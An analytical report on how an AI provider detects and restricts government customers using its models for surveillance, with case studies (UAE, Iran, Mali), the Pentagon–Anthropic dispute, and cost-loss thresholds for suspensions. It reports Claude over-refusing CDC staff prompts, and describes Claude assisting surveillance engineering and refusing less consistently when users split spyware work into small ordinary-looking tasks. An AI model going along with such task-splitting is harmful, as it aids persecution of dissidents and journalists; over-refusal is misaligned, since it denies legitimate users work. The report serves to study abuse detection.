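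An influence operation tied to officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had also gone public by the time Anthropic banned it. In hundreds of sessions, one user gave Claude the same mission of dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, worldwide. The user ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and set up a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one. Part of the operation targeted people who investigate atrocities, though it wasn't mass surveillance. Claude compiled dossiers on United Nations experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan, and wrote testimony that didn't mention the UAE for two people to deliver to the UN Human Rights Council.

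Anthropic couldn't confirm that the testimony or the dossiers reached their intended audiences. It could close the Claude account but not the 300 influencer accounts, which were on other companies' platforms, so it shared identifying details with other firms.

In Iran, two units with 16 Claude accounts between them were improving an existing surveillance apparatus. Both fed a case-management system called Arman, which kept a file on each person with their national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and a tab labelled "action". One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. It used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and name 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other unit, based in Qom, built a Firefox extension that looked like a prayer-times tool but collected the identities of social media users.

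Claude refused when the Iranian users asked openly for profiling or propaganda, but it helped with much of the software. A request to connect a form to a database looks the same whether the database lists records of library books or of dissidents. The extension was in use before the ban, and Anthropic doesn't claim to have disabled the extension or Arman.

The Malian system, Lakana 360, was the furthest out of reach. A consultant who probably lived in Bamako used Claude to do most of the engineering for the platform, which covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise a person's voice after they change SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, and infer secret meetings. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, and the consultant designed the platform to get around that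 requirement.

One component writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number. The operator asked for its warrant requirement to be removed, and the design reclassified the component as a national pipeline, with the warrant check off by default and no limit on how long data could be kept. A developer might remove such a check for innocent reasons, such as testing the software with invented data. But this customer was a state intelligence service, in a country where Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented security forces abducting opposition figures and journalists. A trigger should fire when a customer like this asks to remove a warrant check.

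Al-Monitor's *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* (2026) notes that the intelligence service installed Lakana 360 on its own machines with a locally run AI model, so Anthropic could not disable it. The ban stopped the consultant from using Claude for further design work. To prevent the deployment, Anthropic would have had to act while the consultant was still writing the code, when the warrant request was visible.

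It is hard to judge whether Anthropic could have acted sooner. The company says its own investigators found the UAE operation, but it doesn't say what drew its attention to the other four, and it gives few dates for when the activity started. Outsiders therefore can't measure the delay between the first sign of abuse and the ban, which a trigger with a deadline is supposed to shorten. Anthropic concedes that in one of the Chinese security cases, Claude complied across many sessions without any intervention.

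### Who was behind the accounts

Anthropic had high confidence that the Iranian units were associated with paramilitary domestic security bodies, partly because they responded to tasks from senior officials. It also had high confidence in the link to UAE officials, and the user's instruction file listed some of them as intended recipients. In the Syrian operation, it had only low confidence that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than a state security body itself. It called the Malian user "likely" a consultant and gave no confidence level for S2T.

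This uncertainty hardly matters when a provider is deciding whether to close an account. Building secret dossiers on dissidents breaks the Usage Policy whether the user is an officer, a contractor or an amateur. Attribution matters when a provider considers wider measures, such as refusing all business with an agency or restricting a whole country. The trigger for a suspension could therefore require only evidence of conduct, while triggers for wider measures would also require evidence of who is responsible. If suspension required both, the operator in Syria could have continued recruiting while investigators worked out who employed whom.

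### What hides abuse from a provider

All of these signs depend on the provider being able to read what customers write. Some customers pay for zero data retention, so the provider or reseller doesn't store prompts and outputs after the model has answered. Businesses have good reasons to want this, such as protecting medical privacy and trade secrets. Automated filters can still block a request as it arrives, but investigators can't later piece together a pattern from hundreds of requests that each looked harmless.

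Anthropic encountered the problem in an investigation of virus research. A platform serving dozens of life scientists in unsupported countries sent its traffic through servers in the United States and used a zero-retention service to hide the content. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026. The operator returned within days, and the scientists kept using Claude through zero-retention partners. A security ministry could presumably get access the same way.

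Contracts and privacy commitments can also limit what cloud companies see. Microsoft, for example, reviewed the Israeli military's use of its services without access to the military's content.

Resellers also hide who the customer is. Anthropic discovered that the Chinese AI company Moonshot had been secretly forwarding some of its customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as its Kimi model's. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. One of the users behind these requests, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded footage of one person from an archive covering hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally.

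DeepSeek, another Chinese AI company, did the same with requests from engineers who were building a case-management system for a city police force. Their tool compared people's movements with police records by national ID number. The engineers thought they were using DeepSeek, while Anthropic's account records pointed to a proxy network. A rule about police customers would not have applied, because Anthropic had no police customer in this case, but investigators could tell the purpose once they read the requests.

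When an account is stolen, the named customer is a victim. Criminals linked to the hacking group ShinyHunters stole the keys that let one company's software use an AI model, and used one of those keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Automatically closing the account would have stopped the attackers but also cut off the company they had robbed, when replacing the key would have been enough.

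Users can also hide a project by dividing it up. An Iranian user building spyware to target people in Iran made ten openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine. Claude refused less consistently when the user split the work into small, ordinary-looking programming tasks over later sessions. A weapons team in northern Yemen used the same tactic. Reviewers who judge one conversation at a time will miss such projects, so a trigger has to be based on the account's whole history, which again raises the problem of retention.

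A provider can't see software running on the client's own machines. The Malian service can run Lakana 360 for years without sending Anthropic another request. The surveillance cases also involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none needed the more powerful Fable or Mythos. A provider that closely watched only the customers of its most powerful models would have missed them all.

### Comparing the cases with the risk ranking

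In the Early Warning Project's 2025–26 ranking, Iran is 15th, Mali 17th and China 27th. The UAE isn't in the top 30, and neither is Israel, whose military was the client in the Microsoft case. The top 30 includes only about 15% of the world's countries, so three of these five countries is more than chance would suggest. But the sample is tiny and not random.

The cases in the surveillance chapter of Anthropic's report don't follow the ranking. Four of the ten case studies concern China and four concern Iran. None concerns any of the 14 governments ranked above Iran, which include those of Myanmar, Sudan and Ethiopia. Those governments may use AI less or buy it elsewhere, or Anthropic's investigators may have looked harder at China and Iran.

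An AI provider can't tell from a country's score what a particular customer is doing. It could not have learned from Mali's rank that a consultant was removing a warrant check, or concluded from the UAE's absence from the list that its officials' projects were harmless. Mali, Iran and China were all missing from Anthropic's list of supported countries in April 2026, which is the company's strictest country restriction, but the users still got in. Another country rule would therefore have added little.

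Abuse may also affect a country other than the customer's own. The Chinese operator was recruiting in Syria, which ranks 20th, and the UAE operation concerned the war in Sudan, which ranks third. A provider might find the ranking more useful if it looked up the countries that appear in a customer's work. Dossiers on UN investigators would deserve a faster review if the investigators were working on Sudan than if they were working on fishing quotas.

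None of this tests how well the ranking predicts client abuse. The project forecasts mass killing within a country, not surveillance, so the absence of the UAE and Israel isn't a failed prediction. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it had found. Its decision is also easier when a user in Tehran breaks its location rules as well as its surveillance rules. A proper test would need a count of each country's government customers, including the harmless ones, which no provider has published.

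### How often bans are wrong

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Readers can compare this figure with three earlier updates, from February 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), August 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and January 2026 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
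|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose about eightfold and successful appeals about 25-fold. Anthropic may have begun using broader detectors, which catch more harmless people. It may also have become more generous on appeal. The rows may also count slightly different things, since the 2025 pages list only violations of the Usage Policy, while the 2026 editions add violations of the terms of service and the rules on supported regions.

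The figures allow only a very wide estimate of wrongful bans. If every successful appeal corrected a mistake and nobody else was wrongly banned, about 0.4% of the bans in early 2026 were errors. If the people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, the share would be 11%, or about 1.2 million accounts. The true share is probably below 11%, because an innocent customer has a strong reason to appeal and someone running thousands of fake accounts has little. It is probably above 0.4%, because some innocent customers will open an account with a competitor instead of appealing.

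Even an exact figure wouldn't show how often Anthropic is wrong about surveillance, because its half-yearly totals combine bans for serious abuse with bans for creating an account from an unsupported location or breaking the terms of service. The totals also leave out how many accounts the detectors flagged and how many a person reviewed. Without those numbers, nobody outside the company can calculate what share of its alarms, as opposed to its bans, are correct for a customer like the security ministry.

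A provider can't learn from appeals how many cases it missed. To estimate that number, it would have to search again by another method. Anthropic has done something similar in biology, where investigators searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. If they did the same for police forces and security ministries, they could count how many of the abusive accounts they found had already been flagged by automated detectors. That would give a rough estimate of the detectors' sensitivity, at least for customers whose content the company can read.

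## What does cutting off a customer or a country achieve, and what does it cost?

When Anthropic banned the consultant behind Mali's interception system, the system kept running. Catching an abusive customer helps the victims only if the customer can do less harm afterwards, so anyone writing a trigger needs to know what each restriction is likely to achieve and who else it will harm.

### How a restriction can reduce harm

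Suppose the provider suspends the security ministry that was matching phone locations against a list of journalists. At best, the ministry has no other way to do the matching and stops. More often it will find a replacement, and the suspension delays the matching while staff move their data and rewrite their software. The replacement may also be worse, so the ministry finds fewer of the people it's looking for.

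The suspension can also have benefits beyond its effect on the client. If the provider publishes what it found, the journalists learn that somebody is tracking their phones and can take precautions. The suspension may deter other ministries that fear losing their access, or rival providers that fear similar publicity.

Delay and loss of quality are easy to underrate. Say a client does harm at a steady rate of $H$ a month, needs $d$ months to switch, and then works with a substitute that is less effective by a fraction $q$. Over $T$ months, the suspension avoids this much harm:

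$$H\,[\,d + q\,(T-d)\,]$$

If the ministry identifies 100 protest organisers a month, it would identify 1,200 in a year. A suspension spares 300 of them if the ministry takes two months to switch suppliers and then identifies 10% fewer people. If it already has a second supplier, the delay $d$ is zero and the suspension spares only 120.

The formula assumes that a worse model does proportionally less harm, which isn't always true. A model that confuses people with similar names might find fewer journalists but lead the police to the wrong home more often.

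### After Microsoft's cut-off

In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud storage and AI services to Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals-intelligence unit, after journalists revealed that the unit was storing Palestinians' intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's servers.

By then, Unit 8200 had apparently moved the archive of calls out of a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands, within days of the investigation the Guardian and its partners published in August, according to Guardian extracts collected by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. The archive held up to 8,000 terabytes, according to Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to requests for comment, so the destination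 is unconfirmed.

If that account is right, the unit moved its data weeks before Microsoft restricted anything, so the decision didn't deprive it of the archive. A provider that investigates publicly for weeks gives the client that time to move its data. Suspending clients before investigating would prevent this, but it would also cut off every customer whom the investigation later clears.

Israel Hayom (2025) reported that the unit could no longer use Microsoft's large-scale data processing, including AI analysis tools, and would need time to move to another cloud. The Israeli military had come to rely on such services to sift phone intercepts, drone video and surveillance footage. An Israeli official nonetheless said that the cut-off had not harmed operations. Officials have an obvious reason to say this, and outsiders can't check it, but it could be true, since the unit had several weeks'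 notice to make other arrangements.

The evidence for deterrence is no better. Amnesty International (2025) said that Microsoft's move sent a strong signal to other companies. If Amazon took the archive, at least one large company was not deterred.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon gives a better idea of how long a large customer needs to replace a model, although in this case the customer cut off the provider.

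US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on military use and allow "all lawful uses", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen.

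On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions, which would treat the company as indispensable rather than dangerous.

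Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that depended on it. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed in early March.

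Anthropic could not have switched off the Pentagon's models. Once it hands a model over to the Pentagon or a contractor, it can't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores. The two restrictions that caused the dispute were written terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

A trigger for a customer like this would have to rely on outside evidence, such as press or whistleblower reports. The provider could then refuse to supply newer models, but the customer would keep the one it had. The refusal would take effect slowly, as the old model fell behind those that other customers could buy.

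### Finding a replacement

The Pentagon found another supplier within hours. Scientific American reported that OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks the same day the government blacklisted Anthropic.

Replacing Claude inside existing systems took much longer. In mid-March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products that US forces were using in operations in Iran (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). By 10 September, about 90% of the classified work had moved, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The Pentagon missed its end-of-August target because so many systems contained Claude, and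 stopped using it in early October, according to a BBC report summarised by the South Korean journalist 정 (*美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, 2026).

The process took about seven months, but the military was never without a model because the Pentagon kept using Claude until the replacements were ready. In the formula above, $d$ was close to zero. A phase-out makes sense for a hospital that has lost its supplier, but it would defeat the purpose of cutting off a secret police force.

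It's hard to say whether the replacements are worse. Michael said soldiers liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. Palantir's Maven platform had used Claude, and the company's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Neither man is neutral, since Michael led the failed negotiations with Anthropic and Palantir sells software to the Pentagon.

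Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the difference on missing features, such as the ability to build AI agents, so the comparison doesn't show that the replacement models themselves are weaker.

Anthropic's refusal did affect the terms on which its rival OpenAI supplied the Pentagon. OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, but after protests from the public and its own staff, it hastily added limits on surveillance like those Anthropic had wanted. This is the best evidence in these cases that one provider's refusal can change what another does. The effect probably depended on publicity, because OpenAI's staff could hardly have demanded the same limits if Anthropic had refused in private.

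Few ministries are as attractive to suppliers as the Pentagon. But a ministry that no company will serve can still use an open-weight model. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own computers, where no provider can suspend it. The best open-weight models trail the strongest closed ones by some months, and running them takes expensive chips and competent staff.

A model that is some months behind the best is usually good enough to translate intercepts or match phone records to names. The surveillance projects that Anthropic described in September hadn't required its most powerful models either. A better model matters more for difficult engineering, such as building the Malian system. A restriction therefore probably achieves most while the client is still building, when it needs the better model and has no working system to fall back on.

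### What the dispute cost Anthropic

Michael set out the government's case in a four-page memo on 2 March. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, that its terms would constrain the military beyond what the law requires, and that the company had become hostile in the press. He also accused Anthropic of wanting to approve operational decisions. He later explained that, in a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions.

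The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, argued more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty about operations when it reserves control over lawful military uses. That concern deserves some weight, since an army could find out during a battle that a trigger has fired.

Anthropic replied that it could not interfere with a deployed model and had never objected to a particular military operation. It had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It sued in two courts on 9 March.

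In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. By then the government had largely backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had not given it a proper chance to respond beforehand. She cited an email from 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, in which Michael told Amodei "we are very close here". She also said that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

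In the other case, which concerned a separate procurement law, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority considered it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the Pentagon believed its contracts allowed. This argument is harder to answer than Michael's claim about interference during operations, because it concerns how Anthropic trains a model before handing it over. The Pentagon tests each new model, but a test can miss a refusal that appears only in unusual circumstances.

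The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

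Anthropic told the California court that, if the measures took full effect, it would lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and billions of dollars of its 2026 revenue. Even a $2 billion loss would be ten times the most the Pentagon agreement could have paid. More than 100 business customers contacted the company because they were worried about the ban, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for work on a Food and Drug Administration contract.

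Anthropic made these estimates itself, and Lin's March order limited the actual damage. The government's lawyers pointed out that the company's valuation had risen. In April, the appeals court declined to suspend the Pentagon's designation and described the danger as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

Microsoft seems to have lost much less than Anthropic. It withdrew certain services from one unit of a foreign army and remained a key supplier to the rest. Anthropic refused terms set by its own government, which could turn every federal agency and many private contractors against it. A provider that applies the same trigger to every government should expect to lose the most when its own government sets it off.

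### When a whole country loses access

Country-wide restrictions also cut off people who have nothing to do with the abuse. A doctor loses help with an unusual diagnosis, a journalist loses a tool for searching leaked documents, and an opposition group loses a translation tool. Their government may lose very little, since it can pay a reseller, buy through a company abroad or install an open-weight model. Ordinary people can try a VPN, but the provider may ban them for it, and in a repressive country they may get into trouble with the police.

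Research on economic sanctions gives little reason to think that hardship restrains a government. The political scientist Dursun Peksen studied countries between 1981 and 2000 and found that sanctions tended to worsen torture, political imprisonment, disappearances and extrajudicial killing. Extensive sanctions did more damage than selective ones. Losing access to an AI model is far milder than losing foreign trade, so the finding applies only loosely, but it is still a reason to doubt that cutting off a country would make its rulers behave better.

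Technology companies have already restricted service in Iran and Russia. In 2019 GitHub, a platform for sharing software code, restricted accounts in Iran to comply with US sanctions. It did not obtain a licence to restore full service until January 2021. During the mass protests of September 2022, when Iran's government was shutting down much of the internet, the US Treasury expanded the online services that American companies could offer Iranians.

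After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the internet carriers Cogent and Lumen cut off Russian customers. About a month later, the US Treasury issued a licence that exempted internet communications with Russia from its sanctions. In both countries, US officials eventually made exceptions so that civilians could communicate with each other and the outside world.

An AI provider could make such an exception from the start by closing only government accounts. Some officials would then sign up as private individuals, so the provider would still have to monitor how accounts were used, but the doctor would not have been cut off.

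Even a narrow restriction can block legitimate users. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Once Anthropic found out, it worked with the agency to solve the problem, but a small clinic abroad might not know whom to contact.

### The order that switched off Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, saying in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to do so to ensure compliance. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) described the order as unprecedented and reported that a US official had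 confirmed it came from the Commerce Department.

An AI company may know where users connect from and how they pay, but neither establishes their nationality. A French engineer in Boston can look the same in that data as an American colleague. After the order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to check users' nationality.

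The same difficulty applies to triggers, because a provider can single out a group of customers only if it can identify them. Suppose a trigger requires a provider to suspend a country's security services. If the provider hasn't already worked out which accounts belong to them, it will either miss many of those accounts or have to suspend every customer in the country.

By Anthropic's account, the evidence behind the order was thin. The letter didn't explain the government's concern, which Anthropic understood to be a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The government may have known more than it disclosed, and Anthropic had a commercial reason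 to defend its product. Still, within hours Anthropic withdrew a model it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, who had no warning.

Customers could switch to Anthropic's other models, which the order did not cover. Anthropic gave no date for restoring the two it had disabled, though by November it had released newer versions of both. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Customers could reasonably ask for the same kind of process when Anthropic suspends them.

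### Which restrictions a provider can undo

The table ranks the main restrictions roughly from cheapest to most expensive, judging by these cases and the terms that providers already use.

| Restriction | Cost if the suspicion is wrong | How easily the provider can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Have a person review the account | Some loss of privacy | Easily, though the reviewer has already read the content |
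| Ask the customer to explain its work | Staff time and some annoyance | Easily, though an abusive client now knows about the suspicion |
| Withdraw one service | The customer loses one tool | Easily, until the customer moves that work elsewhere |
| Suspend the whole account | All work that depends on the model stops | Access returns quickly, but the lost time doesn't |
| End the contract | The customer has to rebuild its systems | With difficulty, once the customer has a new supplier |
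| Publish the client's name | Lasting damage to its reputation | Hardly at all |
| Close a country | Everyone there loses access | On paper in a day, but users may have left and projects collapsed |

The first three do little enough harm to use on fairly weak evidence. A suspension can also do little harm if it lasts a day and a person reviews it promptly, but it does much more when a hospital or an air-defence unit depends on the model. Ending a contract and publishing a name need much firmer evidence. Cutting off a country is the hardest to justify as a response to client abuse, because it harms the most bystanders and the government responsible has the best chance of getting around it.

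Even the reversible restrictions reduce some of the provider's influence. Michael concluded from the dispute that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model, and the Pentagon now buys from several companies. An abusive ministry that regains access after a suspension will probably find a second supplier too, so the next suspension will hardly delay it.

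## How strong must a warning be before a provider acts?

The strength of evidence a restriction needs depends on how much harm the restriction would do, how much harm it would avert and how bad the abuse would be. Suppose the provider's employee thinks there is a 5% chance that the security ministry is hunting protest organisers. That may be enough reason to read the ministry's recent requests, but it is a poor reason to cut off the whole country.

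### Deriving the threshold

Let $p$ be the probability that the abuse is real, and $L$ the harm the client will do if the provider does nothing. Let $e$ be the share of that harm a restriction prevents, and $C$ the harm the restriction itself causes, including harm to innocent customers and bystanders.

If the provider does nothing, the expected harm is $pL$. If it restricts access, it incurs $C$ whether or not the suspicion is right, and an abusive client still does the rest of the harm. The expected total is then $C + p(1-e)L$. Restricting is better when this total is smaller than $pL$, which simplifies to:

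$$p \times e \times L > C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{C}{eL}$$

The fraction on the right is the threshold. It falls when the abuse is more serious, or when the restriction is more effective or has smaller downsides. If $C$ is larger than $eL$, the threshold is above 100%, so the restriction isn't worthwhile even when the provider is certain of abuse.

In the earlier example, suspending the ministry averted 25% of the harm, or only 10% if the ministry already had a second supplier. With a second supplier, the provider therefore needs a probability of abuse two and a half times as high to justify suspension, even though the abuse is just as bad and suspension has the same downsides.

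### The cost-loss model in weather forecasting

Meteorologists have used this reasoning, called the cost-loss model, for about a century. *Predictability and economic value* (Richardson) traces it to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström on weather warnings. In the model's simplest form, protection prevents the whole loss, so $e$ is 1 and the threshold is $C/L$. *Firm Behavior in the Face of Severe Weather* (Howard, Klockow-McClain and colleagues, 2021) credits Thompson (1952) with that rule and Murphy (1976) with extending the model to protection that prevents only part of the loss.

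Thresholds differ greatly between users of the same forecast. Richardson cites estimates of $C/L$ of 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. A raisin grower should therefore cover the fruit at a 3% chance of rain, while a road authority should wait for a 12.5% chance of ice. Humanitarian agencies face a similar choice when they decide whether to release money before a flood or drought, and MacLeod, Kniveton and Todd note that cost-loss analysis has already supported such decisions.

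The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events given a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time. The Early Warning Project's scores may be too high. In its historical analysis, the average score was 3% even for countries where no mass killing followed, but new mass killings began in only about 1.6% of countries in a typical two-year period. If the scores are about double the true probabilities, a provider should halve them before comparing them with a threshold.

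A more important difference is that a raisin grower pays for the covers and would also bear the loss of the raisins, while an AI provider loses the contract but strangers suffer the abuse. Suppose the provider bears only 1% of the harm, through lawsuits and bad press. If it counts only its own losses, a threshold that should be 4% becomes 400%, which no probability can reach, so it never acts. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has to count the harm to strangers in full.

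### A trial run on armed conflict

In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Mueller and Rauh (2021) applied the same logic to war. They trained a model on conflict histories and more than four million newspaper articles to forecast each month whether violence would break out in a peaceful country. They then asked how high the forecast risk must be before a policymaker should intervene, assuming an intervention costs $1 billion and a conflict does $100 billion of damage.

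If interventions prevent a quarter of the conflicts they target, the formula gives a threshold of 1 ÷ (0.25 × 100), or 4%. Mueller and Rauh calculated a best threshold of 4.7% by counting the hits and false alarms their forecasts produced between 2005 and 2020. If interventions prevent only one conflict in 20, the formula gives 20%, and Mueller and Rauh's result was close to that. The higher threshold would have led to about ten interventions a month instead of 25.

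Those cut-offs are only as reliable as the assumed costs. Mueller and Rauh call their assumptions relatively conservative, but they count a single death in armed conflict as an outbreak. At $100 billion each, the 2,112 outbreaks in their data would have cost more than $200 trillion. A more realistic average would be lower, which would raise the threshold. A provider can make the same mistake by defining abuse broadly when it counts cases but basing its estimate of $L$ on a massacre.

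### What a 5% warning justifies

About 5% of the Early Warning Project's alarms are followed by a new mass killing. At that probability, a restriction that would avert half the harm of a killing is justified only if that harm is more than 40 times the harm the restriction itself causes. If the restriction would avert only a tenth, the harm of the killing has to be more than 200 times as great.

Closer review can meet that test even when cutting off a country can't. The table uses invented figures and sets the harm the ministry would do at 1,000 units.

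| Action | Cost | Share of harm averted | Threshold | Expected harm averted at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review the ministry's account | 2 | 10% | 2% | 5 |
| Suspend the account | 100 | 25% | 40% | 12.5 |
| Close the country | 500 | 30% | None (above 100%) | 15 |

At 5%, only the review prevents more harm than it causes. Reviewing an account doesn't stop abuse by itself, so the 10% comes from the suspensions that follow. That figure is net of the harm the suspensions cause, and it assumes that reviewers recognise two-thirds of real abuse and never suspend an innocent ministry.

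A provider should also compare each restriction with the next milder one. Closing the country prevents slightly more harm than suspending the ministry, because officials can no longer sign up as private individuals. But preventing that last 5% of the harm is worth only 50 units, and the closure adds 400 units of losses. The provider would need to make this comparison even if closing the country caused small enough losses to pass the formula on its own.

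A warning should state a probability, because each action has its own threshold. Howard and colleagues surveyed nearly 500 firms around Dallas and Fort Worth about tornado warnings. Around 70% of such warnings are false alarms. Given an ordinary yes-or-no warning, 80% of the firms said they would take costly action, such as stopping work. When told that the chance of a tornado was 25%, only 19% said they would. The firms were answering a questionnaire and might behave differently in a real storm. Still, an executive who hears only that the ministry is "high risk" could overreact too, or could do nothing because the last such warning was false.

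If people do stop listening, low thresholds lose some of their value. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith calculate that Aesop's villagers would lose $60 of work by running to the hillside and $600 of sheep by staying at home when a wolf came. On those figures, the boy should cry wolf whenever the chance of a wolf is at least 10%. Up to 90% of his alarms might then be false, but the villagers in the fable stopped responding after two or three false alarms.

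Roulston and Smith then suppose that people respond more often when the warning threshold is higher. In the simplest version of their model, with a very small cost of acting, the best threshold rises to about 58%. Raising it helps much less when high-probability warnings are rare, as they are for mass killing, because people who respond only to near-certainty will hardly ever respond. Paying people to read every flagged account is a better remedy for a provider than raising its threshold for review.

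### Combining pieces of evidence

Few warnings will justify a suspension on their own, so reviewers need a way to add up evidence. The tool for this is the likelihood ratio, which is how often an indicator appears when abuse is real divided by how often it appears when the client is harmless. It multiplies the odds of abuse:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{indicator} \mid \text{abuse})}{P(\text{indicator} \mid \text{no abuse})}$$

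Suppose the provider starts with a 5% probability that a security ministry is abusive, which is odds of 1 to 19. The ministry then asks the provider to remove a warrant check. If 40% of abusive ministries make this request and 2% of harmless ones do, the likelihood ratio is 20, so the odds rise to 20 to 19, or a probability of about 51%. An investigator then finds that the ministry's list of phone numbers includes journalists, which is five times as likely if the ministry is abusive. If this indicator is independent of the first, the odds become 100 to 19, or about 84%.

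| Evidence | Probability of abuse | Harm must exceed cost by, if the restriction averts half | If it averts a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alarm | 5% | 40 times | 200 times |
| With the warrant request | 51% | about 4 times | about 20 times |
| With the journalists' numbers | 84% | 2.4 times | 12 times |

An indicator's strength depends on both how common it is among abusive clients and how rare it is among harmless ones. If every ministry, abusive or harmless, asks the model to translate documents, that request has a ratio of 1. The detector in the earlier example of a million accounts has a ratio of 950, but the odds that an account was abusive were only about 1 to 10,000 before it was flagged, so most of the detector's alarms were still false.

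Evidence can also count in a client's favor. If the ministry produces a court order, and a harmless client is ten times as likely as an abusive one to have such an order, a 51% probability of abuse falls to about 10%. A lack of suspicious requests is reassuring only if the provider could have seen such requests.

### When two reports share one source

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only when each piece of evidence adds something new. Suppose a newspaper, relying on a former officer, accuses the ministry of tracking protesters, and a month later a human rights group publishes the same accusation. If a reviewer starts with a 5% probability that the accusation is true and gives each report a ratio of 20, the first report raises the probability to 51% and the second raises it to 95%. But if the group relied on the same officer and checked nothing else, both reports would be wrong if the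 officer lied. The second report then adds no evidence, and the probability should stay at 51%.

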